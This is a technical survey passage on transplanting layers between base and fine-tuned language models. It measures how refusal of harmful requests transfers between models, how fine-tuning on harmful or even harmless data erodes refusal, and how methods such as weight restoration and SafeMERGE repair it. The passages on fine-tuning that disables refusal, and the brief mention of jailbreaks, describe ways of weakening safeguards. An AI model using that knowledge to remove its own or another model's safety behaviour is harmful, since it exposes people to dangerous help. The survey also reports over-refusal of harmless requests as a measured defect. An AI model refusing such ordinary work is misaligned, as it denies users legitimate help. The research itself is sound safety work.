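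Prakash and colleagues found that the base model kept its full accuracy when they replaced the outputs of all but 72 attention heads with averages. With the same 72 heads, the arithmetic models reached 72% to 73% accuracy, most of what they could do with all their heads. The researchers then ran a fine-tuned model and the base model on the same text and copied the outputs of selected heads from the fine-tuned model into the base model, a method they call *cross-model activation patching*. Copying only the outputs of the heads that fetch the object's name raised the base model's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models. They concluded that fine-tuning had strengthened the existing mechanism, although the arithmetic models used additional heads for the task.

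*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports a similar result for a model fine-tuned on one grammatical task, identifying which person in a sentence receives something. Copying the fine-tuned model's attention patterns into the original model improved the contribution of each head in the original circuit.

These experiments feed a tuned model's states into base layers, which roughly corresponds to comparing $Y_{TB}$ with $Y_{BB}$. They show that base layers can use what a tuned model computes. They don't run tuned late layers on base states, so they can't show whether a change in the late layers would still have its effect without the rest of the tuning.

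Loos and Eberle's cache swaps gave a partly similar result. Capabilities mostly stayed with the weights that write the reply, much as OpenMath2's late layers keep their effect on base states. Loos and Eberle also sorted their results by whether the tuned cache was enough to produce a behavior and whether the tuned model relied on it. Only misalignment in the Qwen models needed both the tuned cache and the tuned weights, and only when the swap left out the last token of the prompt. These small LoRA runs therefore show much less interaction than the released instruct models do, at least when the split is between reading the prompt and writing the reply instead of between early and late layers.

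### Identical answers, requested in words or in code

Comparing released models can't establish why $C$ varies, because they differ in too many ways. Zhou therefore trained pairs of models to give exactly the same answers, changing only the way the answers were requested in the prompt.

Each problem required an answer in plain text, JSON, XML or reversed form. One version of the training data named the form in an ordinary instruction, while the other used invented codes such as "::DAX::", whose meanings the model had to learn. The problems, answers, number of updates and LoRA settings were the same for both. Zhou trained Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B on each version three times, with different random seeds and 1,928 examples each time.

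The test used 117 new problems in all four forms, 468 cases in total. The score was again a logit margin, now at the first token of the answer, between the correct token and the strongest wrong token that the base model favored when it saw no instruction or code. Before training anything, Zhou chose the comparison to report, which was $C$ with codes minus $C$ with ordinary instructions:

| Base model | Three seeds | Average | 95% interval |
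|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | +3.05, +9.50, +4.13 | +5.56 | 3.07 to 9.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +2.09, +3.72, +6.73 | +4.18 | 2.11 to 6.70 |

Learning codes made the late layers depend more on the tuned early layers in all six comparisons. If the direction were random, all six would be positive one time in 64. The size of the effect is much less certain, since it varies threefold between seeds on the same base model.

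The result for ordinary instructions is easy to understand. A base model has seen many requests for JSON, so its early layers probably already encode that the output should be JSON, and the tuned late layers can use this. A code means nothing to the base model, but the model's states still carry some trace of which code appeared. The late layers could in principle have learned to look up the code's meaning by themselves, but evidently part of the lookup ended up in the early layers.

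These differences between two kinds of training don't show whether $C$ itself is positive. In two of the three Llama runs with codes, $C$ was still negative, so the tuned late layers had a larger effect after base states than after tuned ones. $C$ was even lower with ordinary instructions. The choice of wrong token also matters. Scoring only the correct token's logit reduced the Qwen average from 5.56 to 2.15 but hardly changed the Llama average.

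A harder objection is that the models trained on codes had more to learn, since the base models could presumably follow some of the ordinary instructions before training. All the trained models used the right form at least 99.8% of the time, and their weight updates were closely matched in size, so neither differing success nor larger weight changes can explain the result. But weight updates of similar size can still change a model's answers by different amounts. The experiment shows that the same answers can depend on early and late layers in different ways, but it doesn't fully separate the novelty of the request from the amount of behavior that training had to change.

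### Other boundaries and other tokens

$C$ stayed positive at every boundary Zhou tried, from 40% of the depth up to the last layer, so the result isn't an accident of where the cut falls. In the four smaller pairs, swapping only the last three layers gave about half of the full $C$, and swapping only the last layer gave 23%. So the dependence doesn't begin at any particular layer. The earlier section on compatibility explains why an overall rotation between the two models' states doesn't account for the dependence.

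The choice of token matters more. The first disagreement is often at the first token of the reply, in 31% of cases for Mistral and 60% for OLMo 2. In the four smaller pairs, $C$ was 1.79 at the first disagreement and 1.01 at a randomly chosen later one. It was only 0.06 when the two tokens the models eventually disagreed on were scored at an earlier point, where the models still agreed. The interaction is therefore still present but weaker at other disagreements, and close to absent where the models agree. Since they agree at most positions in many texts, an average over all tokens would be much smaller than 1.68.

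In another check, either the tuned model or the base model wrote the first 4, 8 or 16 tokens, and the next token was scored if the two models disagreed on it. $C$ was 1.51 after the tuned model's text and 1.49 after the base model's.

Zhou also extended the score from one token to short continuations. For four instruction-tuned Llama models, each network assigned a probability to the tuned model's next nine tokens and to the base model's next nine. $C$, measured by the difference in log probability, rose from 1.17 for the first token to 2.71 for all nine. The other eight tokens added about 0.19 each, a sixth of the first token's contribution.

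The same extension complicates the result for OpenMath2. Its late layers work on base states when the score covers a single token. Over nine tokens of mathematics, the result depends on the output head and final normalization, which belong to neither half of the model. $C$ was −4.67 with the tuned model's versions and +1.81 with the base model's.

To test what the base states lack, Zhou measured the average difference between the base model's states at layer 29 and those of each of five tuned Llama models, then added it to the base states. Adding the whole difference recovered 93% of the margin missing from the hybrid with tuned late layers. Adding only the part along the 256 main directions, out of 4,096, recovered 63%, and random changes recovered nothing. Differences taken from a different tuned model helped somewhat, so part of what the base states lack seems to be common to several kinds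 of tuning.

### From one token to a whole reply

All of these scores come from running the hybrids on a fixed text. Zhou didn't generate replies with the four combinations, so $C$ doesn't show whether a base model with tuned late layers would make a usable assistant. The prompts also had no chat template, and Loos and Eberle found that template tokens can carry much of a trained behavior. With a template, base early layers might leave out more of the information that the tuned late layers use.

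A single token can at least affect what follows. On school mathematics problems, Zhou took a point where a tuned model and its base model disagreed on the next token, and made the intact tuned model continue from one token or the other. Llama 3.1 Instruct solved 74.9% of the problems when continuing from its own token and 71.7% when continuing from the base model's. Tülu 3 solved 80.9% and 78.4%, respectively. These gains are small, and an intact model rather than a hybrid wrote the rest of each solution.

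*The Convergence Gap* (Zhou, 2026) tested whole replies from the opposite hybrid, the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B with the base model's late MLPs. Blind judges preferred the intact tuned model on 94.7% of prompts that tested its manner as an assistant, and the average score for that manner was 3.93 for the hybrid and 4.73 for the intact model. Replacing the early MLPs instead left the score at 4.75. Accuracy on knowledge questions fell slightly and accuracy on reasoning problems rose. The tuned late MLPs therefore affect the assistant's manner even when the early layers are also tuned, at least in this model, which Zhou picked because the late MLPs had the largest effects there.

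The reverse arrangement, with base early layers under tuned late ones, is the one in which Sharma and Trivedi found representational inertia.

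## Which transplanted layers make a model refuse harmful requests?

Small groups of transplanted layers transfer only a little refusal. In the most detailed experiment so far, Zong and colleagues copied weights from a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training. They gave the resulting hybrids 100 harmful requests that the safety-trained model refused and the other model answered. The hybrid with every MLP weight copied refused 61 of them, while the hybrid with only the best four-layer block of MLP weights refused 13.

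Zong and colleagues conclude that refusal depends mostly on the MLPs and is concentrated around layers 8 to 11, counting from 0. Both claims are weaker than they look, because the MLPs contain most of a model's weights and layers 8 to 11 often beat the next-best block by a single prompt.

### Halves, groups of five, MLPs and attention

Each model in the first pair has 28 layers. The host is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which reasons in writing before it answers. The donor, RealSafe-R1-7B, is the same model after safety training on about 15,000 examples. Roughly two thirds of the examples are plain harmful requests, and the rest are jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). Each model in the second pair has 32 layers. The host is Llama-3.1-8B, and the donor is saferlhf_ultra_sft, a safety-tuned model.

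For each pair, Zong and colleagues took harmful prompts from three public test sets, TwinPrompt, SGXSTest and AdvBench, and kept 30 from each after the filtering described earlier. For the R1 pair, they also built the larger set of 100 by joining actions from a list to randomly chosen opening phrases and applying the same filter. A reply counted as a refusal only if it explicitly turned the request down as harmful or unethical. Evasive but harmless answers didn't count, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean a hybrid gave dangerous help.

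Here are the numbers of refusals, with the three public sets added together:

| Tuned weights copied into the host | R1 pair, 100 prompts | R1 pair, 90 public prompts | Llama pair, 90 public prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First five layers | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Middle five layers | 8 | 21 | 0 |
| Last five layers | 8 | 13 | 0 |
| First half | 24 | 29 | 30 |
| Second half | 44 | 38 | 2 |
| Attention weights, all layers | 8 | 17 | 5 |
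| MLP weights, all layers | 61 | 63 | 42 |

In the R1 pair, the second half of the layers contributed more to refusal on the larger set and on AdvBench, but the two halves contributed about equally on TwinPrompt and SGXSTest. In the Llama pair, nearly all of the transferable refusal came from the first half.

Neither half of the tuned layers is enough on its own in either pair. On the larger set, the R1 donor refused 100 prompts, while the hybrids with one tuned half refused 24 and 44, a total of 68. If a hybrid with both halves refuses about as often as the donor, the remaining 32 refusals need tuned layers from both. In the Llama pair, the same reasoning applies to 58 of the donor's 90 refusals. Refusal in that pair mostly depends on a combination of layers from both halves, so no single block could be expected to transfer much of it.

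### Do the MLPs matter more, or are they just bigger?

Copying the MLP weights produced at least 2.7 times as many refusals as copying the attention weights in all six combinations of model pair and public test set. But there are far more MLP weights to copy. In these models, an MLP has three matrices of $dm$ weights, where $d$ is the width of the residual stream and $m$ the width of the MLP. Attention has two matrices of $d^2$ weights, for the queries and the output, and two smaller ones of $dk$ weights, for the keys and values. The ratio of MLP to attention weights in a layer is therefore

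$$\frac{3dm}{2d^2 + 2dk} = \frac{3m}{2(d+k)}$$

For the R1 pair, $d$ = 3,584, $m$ = 18,944 and $k$ = 512, so the ratio of MLP weights to attention weights is 6.9. For the Llama pair, $d$ = 4,096, $m$ = 14,336 and $k$ = 1,024, so the ratio is 4.2. On the 100 prompts, the MLP hybrid refused 7.6 times as often as the attention hybrid, so MLP and attention weights transferred about the same amount of refusal per weight.

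The single-block results allow a more direct comparison between MLPs and attention. Zong and colleagues divided the MLPs of the R1 pair into seven blocks of four layers and copied each block by itself. One block contains about 815 million weights, nearly as many as the attention matrices of all 28 layers (822 million). On the 100 prompts, copying a single block produced between 4 and 13 refusals, with an average of 7 or 8, and copying the attention matrices produced 8. On the 90 public prompts, copying the attention matrices produced 17 refusals, which is more than six of the seven blocks did.

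In the Llama pair, transplanting the attention weights, which are about as numerous as the MLP weights of eight layers, produced 5 refusals in 90. Transplanting the two MLP blocks that greedy selection picked first produced 7, even though the search chose those blocks separately for each test set to score as high as possible.

So there is little sign that MLP weights transfer refusal better than the same number of attention weights. The comparison is imperfect because the attention weights come from all depths while an MLP block covers only four layers, and copying from all depths may help if distant layers work together. Copying the same number of MLP weights from positions throughout the network would settle the question. Someone who wants to transfer refusal still has to copy the MLPs, because attention alone transfers so little.

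### Are layers 8 to 11 special?

The block at layers 8 to 11 came first in all six greedy searches on the public prompts and was also the best single block on the larger set. These layers are below the middle of the network in both pairs, at 29% to 43% of the depth in the R1 pair and 25% to 38% in the Llama pair, although Zong and colleagues describe the result as a concentration in the middle. In the R1 pair, they are in the lower half, which transferred less refusal than the upper half on the larger set.

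The margins are also very small. Each cell gives the number of refusals in 30 prompts:

| Pair and test set | Layers 8–11 | Best other block |
|---|---|---|
| R1, TwinPrompt | 7 | 6 |
| R1, SGXSTest | 3 | 3 (four blocks) |
| R1, AdvBench | 10 | 9 |
| Llama, TwinPrompt | 2 | 1 |
| Llama, SGXSTest | 0 | 0 (all blocks) |
| Llama, AdvBench | 1 | 0 |

Transplanting layers 8 to 11 produced 13 refusals on the 100 prompts, and the runner-up, layers 20 to 23, produced 11. Zong and colleagues broke ties between blocks by choosing the one with more safe answers that weren't refusals.

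Chance alone can move a count by more than that. The models generated text with some randomness (a sampling temperature of 0.6), so the same hybrid can refuse a prompt in one run and answer it in the next. In one test with harmless prompts, Zong and colleagues added MLP blocks to the R1 host in three different orders and counted refusals in 30 prompts at every step. By the last step, all three hybrids had every MLP weight tuned and were therefore identical, but they refused 3, 3 and 6 prompts.

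Randomness also makes the host's baseline of zero refusals uncertain. The host answered each harmful prompt once during filtering, but it might refuse some of them on a second run, and Zong and colleagues don't report one. They also let the hybrids write up to 2,000 tokens, compared with 1,200 during filtering, which gives a reasoning model more room to reach a refusal. Three five-layer groups each produced 8 refusals, and the unmodified host might have produced some of those too. This is less of a concern in the Llama pair, where many hybrids refused nothing.

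Still, layers 8 to 11 ranked first in every test, which would be an odd coincidence if all blocks were equally useful. The tests aren't independent, since they reuse two pairs of models, but these layers probably do transfer somewhat more refusal than other blocks of the same size. They recover only 13% of the refusal behavior on the larger set, though, so they are far from containing all of it.

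Zong and colleagues also copied the MLPs of layers 8 to 11 in the R1 pair one, two and three at a time. Layer 8 produced the most refusals of any single layer on all three public sets, with 3, 5 and 6 out of 30, but it beat the next-best layer by only one each time. The combinations follow no clear pattern. Copying layers 8 and 10 together gave 7 refusals on TwinPrompt, as many as copying the whole block, but none on SGXSTest, where layer 8 alone had given 5. With counts this small, searching for a single layer responsible for refusal mostly picks up noise.

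### Adding one block after another

Zong and colleagues also ran greedy selection on the 100 harmful prompts, and separately on 100 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones:

| MLP blocks copied | Layers added (harmful prompts) | Harmful prompts refused | Layers added (harmless prompts) | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8–11 | 13 | 8–11 | 1 |
| 2 | 16–19 | 29 | 12–15 | 2 |
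| 3 | 20–23 | 42 | 24–27 | 7 |
| 4 | 24–27 | 52 | 20–23 | 14 |
| 5 | 4–7 | 54 | 0–3 | 18 |
| 6 | 12–15 | 64 | 4–7 | 23 |
| 7 | 0–3 | 61 | 16–19 | 33 |

The second step suggests that blocks can produce more refusals together than the sum of their separate counts. Layers 16 to 19 gave at most 7 refusals alone and layers 8 to 11 gave 13, but the two blocks together gave 29. The effect is smaller over the whole sequence, since the seven single-block scores add up to between 51 and 57, not far below the 61 refusals from all the MLPs.

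At the last step, refusals fall from 64 prompts to 61, a difference well within the range of chance. Zong and colleagues take the drop as evidence that adding aligned weights can reduce refusal, but greedy selection also makes a drop at the end more likely. The score reported at each earlier step is the highest of several candidates, so chance tends to inflate it. At the last step only one block remains, so there is only one candidate and selection can't inflate its score.

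Some drops on the public sets are larger. In the R1 pair on TwinPrompt, adding layers 0 to 3 last lowered refusals from 24 to 19 out of 30. In the Llama pair on SGXSTest, adding layers 20 to 23 lowered them from 8 to 4. Five of the six sequences contain at least one drop, but different blocks cause it. It is plausible that some tuned blocks reduce refusal in some hybrids, though Zong and colleagues' counts are too small to identify which. *SLDR* (2026), which describes a method for repairing safety after fine-tuning, offers some independent support. It finds that scaling up some individual layers raises refusal, while scaling up others lowers it.

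The clearest interaction between blocks increased refusals in the Llama pair on TwinPrompt. The hybrid with six of the eight blocks refused 10 of 30 prompts. Adding layers 24 to 27 raised this to 12. Adding layers 20 to 23 instead can't have done better, or greedy selection would have picked them. With both blocks, the hybrid refused 21. Either block alone adds at most 2 refusals, but together they add 11, a difference that chance does not easily explain. Greedy selection ranked layers 20 to 23 last, yet they produced the largest gain in the sequence. A block's place in a greedy ranking is therefore weak evidence of how much the full set depends on it.

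None of these experiments tests whether layers 8 to 11 are necessary, because greedy selection always added this block first and every later hybrid in each sequence includes it. Testing necessity would require a restoration.

### Refusing harmless requests

Safety training often makes a model refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as asking how to kill a computer process. Transplants can transfer this over-refusal. The R1 hybrid refused 33 of the 100 harmless prompts when all MLP weights were copied. Copying the attention weights led to 2 such refusals, the first half of the layers to 4, the second half to 7, and the five-layer groups to none.

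Zong and colleagues filtered the harmless prompts like the harmful ones, keeping only those that the donor refused and the host answered. The donor had therefore wrongly refused all 100 harmless prompts, so the figure of 33 isn't the hybrid's over-refusal rate in ordinary use. The MLP weights transferred about a third of the donor's mistaken refusals and about three fifths of its correct ones. The transplant somewhat favored correct refusals, but not nearly enough to separate them from the mistaken ones.

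The two searches in the greedy table added blocks in different orders, so only the first and last rows describe the same hybrid on both sides. In the six-block row, for example, the 64 correct refusals and the 23 mistaken ones come from different hybrids.

On TwinPrompt, where the harmful and harmless counts do come from the same hybrids, the R1 hybrid with five blocks refused 21 of 30 harmful prompts and 5 of 30 harmless ones. With six blocks it refused 24 and 9, and with all seven it refused 19 and 11. Leaving out one or two blocks looks better than copying all seven. Copying only the second half of the network also looks like a good trade-off. On the larger sets, it produced 44 correct refusals, almost three quarters as many as the full set of MLPs, and about a fifth as many mistaken refusals.

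There is only weak evidence that the Llama pair is more precise. Its MLP hybrid refused none of the harmless TwinPrompt requests, but only five of these had passed the filter, so the true refusal rate could still be as high as 45%. On SGXSTest, the same hybrid refused 4 of 30 harmful prompts (13%) and 3 of 18 harmless ones (17%), so it did not refuse harmful prompts at a higher rate.

### What the hosts already had

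The host in the R1 pair was already a tuned reasoning model, so it may have had some ability to refuse before the transplant. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) reports that disabling neurons tied to reasoning in an R1 model restored safe behavior without adding weights. If the same is true here, the RealSafe weights may mainly reactivate refusals that reasoning training had suppressed, and the layers that recognize a harmful request and phrase the reply could be outside the transplanted ones.

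The Llama pair has the opposite problem. Zong and colleagues' description leaves unclear which model the donor was tuned from, but if it was Llama's instruct version, the transplant also has to carry general instruction training. A model that only continues text may need a good deal of that training before it can write a coherent refusal. This might explain why transplanting single blocks did almost nothing in the Llama pair. Zong and colleagues instead suggest that the cause is differences in the amount and variety of safety training, but they didn't test this.

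Both pairs have between seven and eight billion weights, and all the prompts are in English. (A later section deals with moving safety training between languages.)

### A clean state can restore damaged refusal

Chat models can easily lose refusal, even when they are fine-tuned on harmless data. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the effects of further training seven chat models on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. Refusal weakened in all 21 LoRA runs, and compliance with harmful requests rose by a median of 22 percentage points. After full fine-tuning, the models complied with 41% to 84% of such requests.

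Refusal can also be easy to restore. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), ten safety examples were enough to undo the damage from training on 100 harmless examples. Starting the reply with "I'm sorry" also helped a great deal. Such damage evidently leaves most of the mechanism for refusing intact.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, used LoRA to train six chat models on up to 100 harmful examples, until the models refused almost nothing. To test which layers restore refusal, they then replaced each trained model's whole residual stream at one layer, for every token, with the original model's. This has the same effect as copying back all the original layers up to that depth.

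Refusal returned abruptly as the patch moved up. In Llama 3.1 8B after 100 harmful examples, patching at layer 12 of 32 gave at most 5% refusals, while patching at layer 15 gave 77% to 91%. Four of the six models crossed the halfway mark at about half their depth, Qwen2.5 14B at 65% and Yi-1.5 9B at 81%. Supplying the clean state from an unrelated harmless prompt did almost nothing, so the repair depends on what the state contains. The layers above the patch still had their harmful training, but they refused when they received a clean state. (In Sharma and Trivedi's experiments, base states had the opposite effect and removed refusal from tuned models, which a later section takes up.)

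The next test was whether the repair needs the whole state. Let $D$ be the matrix of differences between clean and damaged states at one layer over the test prompts, and let $u$ be the direction that captures most of it (its top left singular vector). One version of the repair adds only the part of the difference along that direction, and another adds everything else:

$$D_{\text{one}} = uu^\top D, \qquad D_{\text{rest}} = D - uu^\top D$$

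These are the shares of 40 harmful prompts that the repaired models refused:

| Damaged model | Layer | Full clean state | One direction | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, attention and MLPs trained | 18 of 32 | 90% | 35% | 28% |
| | 26 of 32 | 95% | 3% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, only attention trained | 22 of 32 | 93% | 0% | 10% |
| | 26 of 32 | 95% | 0% | 7% |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 40 of 48 | 85% | 17% | 3% |
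| OLMo 2 13B | 17 of 40 | 93% | 82% | 5% |
| | 22 of 40 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The missing refusal signal is close to a single direction in OLMo 2, but in Llama and Yi, restoring one direction brings back far fewer refusals than restoring the full state. The most striking case is Llama with only its attention weights trained, where the direction and the rest of the state each restore almost no refusals alone but restore nearly all of them together. These results come from four training runs, so the difference may be specific to these models rather than their families.

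### Copying aligned weights back

Patching requires running a clean model alongside the damaged one. A more practical repair is to permanently copy back some of the original weights and leave the rest fine-tuned, so that the model keeps its new skill.

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning*, copied back individual weights instead of whole layers. For 256 harmful prompts, they computed the average internal state in the original and the fine-tuned model at a point two thirds of the way up. They then looked for weights below that point that would bring the two averages closer together. If $g$ is the gradient of the mismatch for a weight, $w_f$ its fine-tuned value and $w$ its original value, the weight is a candidate when

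$$g\,(w_f - w) > 0$$

This means a step of gradient descent would move the weight towards its original value. Each round restores the 0.2% of candidates with the largest gradients, for up to 20 rounds.

Across 125 fine-tuned models, the share of harmful questions that received a harmful answer fell from 33.25% to 1.74%, while task performance dropped by 2.9% on average. The starting figure is high because four in five models had harmful examples in their training data. Most models trained on clean data were still fairly safe.

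Yang and colleagues also varied how far up the network they looked. Safety improved as they raised the cutoff from one third of the depth to two thirds, but hardly improved after that. This suggests that the early layers alone can't repair refusal and that the last third is mostly unnecessary, at least for this method.

Ao, Dong and colleagues (2025) came closer to a layer transplant in *Safe Pruning LoRA*. In a model tuned with LoRA, deleting the correction to a matrix restores its aligned weights exactly. They deleted the ten corrections that fit worst with the difference between the aligned model and its base. They call these corrections "layers", but each appears to apply to only one attention matrix, so the ten amount to much less than ten full layers.

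Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, blended weights instead of restoring them. They trained a second LoRA correction on safety data and mixed it into the task correction wherever the latter had strayed too far from the safe direction:

$$\Delta W_{\text{merged}} = \alpha\,\Delta W_{\text{task}} + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta W_{\text{safe}}$$

Results were best with $\alpha$ between 0.6 and 0.9, so the task correction still made up most of each mixture. In Llama 2, the method changed 28 of the 64 corrected matrices.

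| Repair and model | Fine-tuning data | Harmful replies: original, fine-tuned, repaired | Task score: fine-tuned, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ao and colleagues, Llama 2 7B Chat | Dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples | 5.2%, 25.3%, 6.9% | 31.0, 30.9 |
| Ao and colleagues, Gemma 7B | Same | 9.3%, 70.5%, 25.6% | 32.6, 34.3 |
| Djuhera and colleagues, Llama 2 7B Chat | School mathematics | 5.0%, 27.8%, 7.5% | 27.4, 27.0 |
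| Djuhera and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | School mathematics | 11.3%, 28.3%, 8.8% | 78.2, 78.5 |
| Djuhera and colleagues, Qwen2 7B Instruct | School mathematics | 18.2%, 25.3%, 8.2% | 70.1, 72.9 |

The percentages aren't comparable between the two methods because Ao and colleagues count any reply without a refusal phrase as harmful, while Djuhera and colleagues use a judge model. In the last two rows, the repaired model is safer than it was before fine-tuning, so some of the improvement must come from the added safety training and not from restoring the safety lost in fine-tuning.

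These repairs are useful, but they don't identify particular refusal layers, because two rather different choices of layers removed most of the damage. Ao and colleagues' method adjusted ten corrections spread over the whole network. An earlier method, SafeLoRA, also adjusts ten, but its were mostly in the first and last layers. When Ao and colleagues projected their ten corrections, as SafeLoRA does, instead of deleting them, Llama 2 gave harmful replies 6.7% of the time, compared with 8.6% for SafeLoRA.

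Restoring more of the original model wasn't always better, either. Deleting 5, 10, 15 and 20 corrections left harmful replies at 7.9%, 6.9%, 7.6% and 8.6%, respectively. Deleting all of them would return the original model, at 5.2%, so the rate must eventually fall again. The rise after ten deletions may be due to an interaction between layers or to noise.

In these two studies, the researchers applied LoRA only to attention weights, so all the damage was there. Changes to attention can therefore disable refusal even when the MLPs keep all their safety training. If refusal needs both attention and MLP weights, this fits Zong and colleagues' finding that attention weights alone transfer little refusal. It is another reason not to treat the MLPs as the place where refusal is stored.

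A repair also must not make the model refuse harmless requests. Mathematics and summarizing tests can't check for this, because they contain nothing that sounds dangerous. When Lee and colleagues added the clean model's refusal direction to a damaged Qwen model over a range of layers, the model refused 98% of harmful requests, close to the original's 99%. But it also refused 66% of plainly harmless requests, none of which the original had refused.

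## Do different judgments in the same model depend on different layers?

Different judgments depended on different layers in the two models Laubrock tested, OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, although the layers partly overlapped in one model. SFT made both models worse at telling whether a human or an AI had written a textbook summary, and the early layers accounted for most of that change. It also made both models much better at judging negated statements, mainly through layers 9 to 16 of 32.

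### Two judgments on one scale

For the first judgment, Laubrock paired each human-written summary of a German textbook chapter with one by ChatGPT, for a total of 119 pairs. The second judgment was whether a statement such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" is true. This test used 300 pairs of true and false statements for the hybrids.

Laubrock converts the differences in log probability between the two answer words into *d′*:

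$$d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(\text{AUC})$$

For authorship, AUC is the chance that a random AI text gets a more "AI"-leaning score than a random human text, and $z$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. At a *d′* of 0, the AI text gets the more "AI"-leaning score in half of such comparisons. This rises to about 62% at +0.43 and falls to about 36% at −0.50. With 300 pairs, the highest possible *d′* is 4.15, which means that all or nearly all comparisons are correct.

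*d′* does not depend on the threshold a model uses to choose between its two answers. This is useful because the models often gave the same answer to nearly every text. The two base models, for example, called almost every negated statement false. A change in *d′* therefore means that a model ranks the texts differently, but its one-word answers may hardly change.

### Early layers for authorship, middle layers for negation

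Apertus gives the clearest comparison, because the same boundary has opposite effects on the two judgments:

| Layers 1–8 | Layers 9–32 | Authorship, *d′* | Negated statements, *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | +0.43 | −0.87 |
| Base | SFT | +0.59 | 4.15 |
| SFT | Base | −0.50 | 1.21 |
| SFT | SFT | −0.04 | 4.15 |

Using SFT layers for the first eight lowers the authorship score by 0.93 when the upper 24 layers are from the base model and by 0.63 when they are from the SFT model. Using SFT layers for the upper 24 raises the score, if anything, by 0.16 when the first eight are base layers and by 0.46 when they are SFT layers, though the 0.16 difference is well within the uncertainty.

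For negated statements, the upper 24 SFT layers are enough for a perfect score (*d′* = 4.15). When Laubrock increased the number of base layers below the SFT layers from 8 to 12, *d′* fell to 1.33, and with 16 it fell to −0.94, so also replacing layers 9 to 16 removed the whole repair. With SFT layers below base layers, 8 SFT layers gave 1.21 and 12 gave the full 4.15. The first eight SFT layers can therefore contribute to the repair, but they aren't necessary when the layers above are tuned. No hybrid had SFT weights only in layers 9 to 16, so we don't know whether those eight layers are enough by themselves.

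The separation is less clean in OLMo 2. SFT lowered its authorship score from −0.12 to −0.50. Putting the bottom six SFT layers into the base model was enough to produce the drop (−0.48), and putting the bottom 16 base layers into the SFT model undid it (−0.01). Swaps in smaller steps showed that the change built up over layers 1 to 14, compared with layers 3 to 8 in Apertus. SFT also raised OLMo 2's score on negated statements from 0.63 to 3.20. This improvement remained when the bottom eight layers of the SFT model were replaced with base layers and disappeared when the bottom 16 were, so the layers involved in negation overlap a good deal with those involved in authorship.

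Attention and MLPs both affect the authorship judgment. In Apertus, putting back only the base model's attention in the first eight layers raised the SFT model from −0.04 to +0.17, putting back only the MLPs raised it to +0.18, and putting back both raised it to +0.59. In OLMo 2, most of the effect came from the MLPs in the first 16 layers.

A linear probe suggests that SFT repaired the models' handling of negation. Laubrock trained the probe to tell true from false on simple statements such as "The city of Bokaro is in India", then applied it to negated ones. In both base models it ranked the negated statements the wrong way round, as it would if the models represented whether the city and country belong together but ignored the "not". After SFT, the same kind of probe ranked them correctly. Laubrock didn't check whether the base models' answers to individual statements followed this pattern.

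### The same judgment on short chats

Laubrock repeated the authorship test on German chat messages cut to their first 25 words. SFT lowered Apertus's score from −0.23 to −0.73 but raised OLMo 2's from −0.07 to +0.38.

Restoring early base layers again reduced the effect. With its first eight layers restored, the Apertus SFT model scored −0.27, close to the base model. Restoring four layers was enough to reduce OLMo 2 to +0.10. But inserting the first eight SFT layers into the base model did not produce the effect this time, leaving Apertus at −0.31 and OLMo 2 at −0.07. It took 16 layers to produce most of it (−0.70 for Apertus and +0.27 for OLMo 2). The early SFT layers were therefore necessary but not sufficient on the chats, whereas they had been both on the textbook summaries.

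This weakens the contrast between the two judgments. Based only on how many SFT layers the Apertus base model needs, authorship on chats looks no shallower than negation. The contrast holds up in the restoration experiment, where putting eight base layers back at the bottom of Apertus removed the effect of SFT on authorship for both kinds of text but left the repair of negation in place.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The authorship prompts were in German and the truth prompts in English, and the texts differ greatly in length. The authorship scores are near chance, while the repaired negation scores are at or near the maximum. At that level, *d′* doesn't fall when a preference weakens, as long as the ranking stays right, so eight base layers might have weakened the repair in Apertus without lowering its score.

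Laubrock also tested a third judgment, whether a hotel review is genuine, but in different models. In Qwen3 8B, a small gain built up gradually over layers 2 to 18, while Gemma 3 4B showed no clear pattern. Sharma and Trivedi reversed several behaviors in six models and found no consistent order by depth, so we shouldn't expect one ranking to hold for every model.

The training data may explain why SFT damaged one judgment and repaired the other. The SFT data for OLMo 2 contained 2,685 requests to judge a statement true or false, and Laubrock found none to judge whether an AI wrote a text. To test the influence of such examples, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without 1,994 correctly labeled authorship judgments of news texts. The extra examples raised *d′* on newspaper articles from −0.06 to 2.18 but lowered it on the chats from 0.04 to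 −0.58, because the features that mark AI-written news don't mark AI-written chat. So a small amount of data can determine whether a judgment improves or worsens. But the run without those examples didn't reproduce the damage done by the official SFT, so the cause of that damage is still unknown. Stitching these fine-tuned models to their base would show whether the data also determine which layers change.

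### Hybrids that score outside the range of their parents

With eight SFT layers below base layers, Apertus scored −0.50 on the textbook summaries, although the base model scored +0.43 and the full SFT model −0.04. The recovered share is

$$R = \frac{-0.50 - 0.43}{-0.04 - 0.43} \approx 2$$

Taken literally, this result would mean that eight layers have twice the effect of all 32. A single SFT layer at the bottom raised the score to +0.73, higher than either parent's, which gives a share of about −0.6. Across all boundaries and both directions, 6 of 18 Apertus hybrids and 4 of 18 OLMo 2 hybrids scored reliably outside their parents' range. Zheng and colleagues saw a milder version of this when swapping 32 middle layers changed timeouts by slightly more than the full difference between the two models.

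The −0.50 hybrid also seems less likely to produce the kind of answer the prompt requires. It gave the two answer words a combined probability of 39%, compared with 68% in the base model and 83% in the SFT model. Part of its low score may therefore come from the mismatch between the layers rather than from anything learned during SFT.

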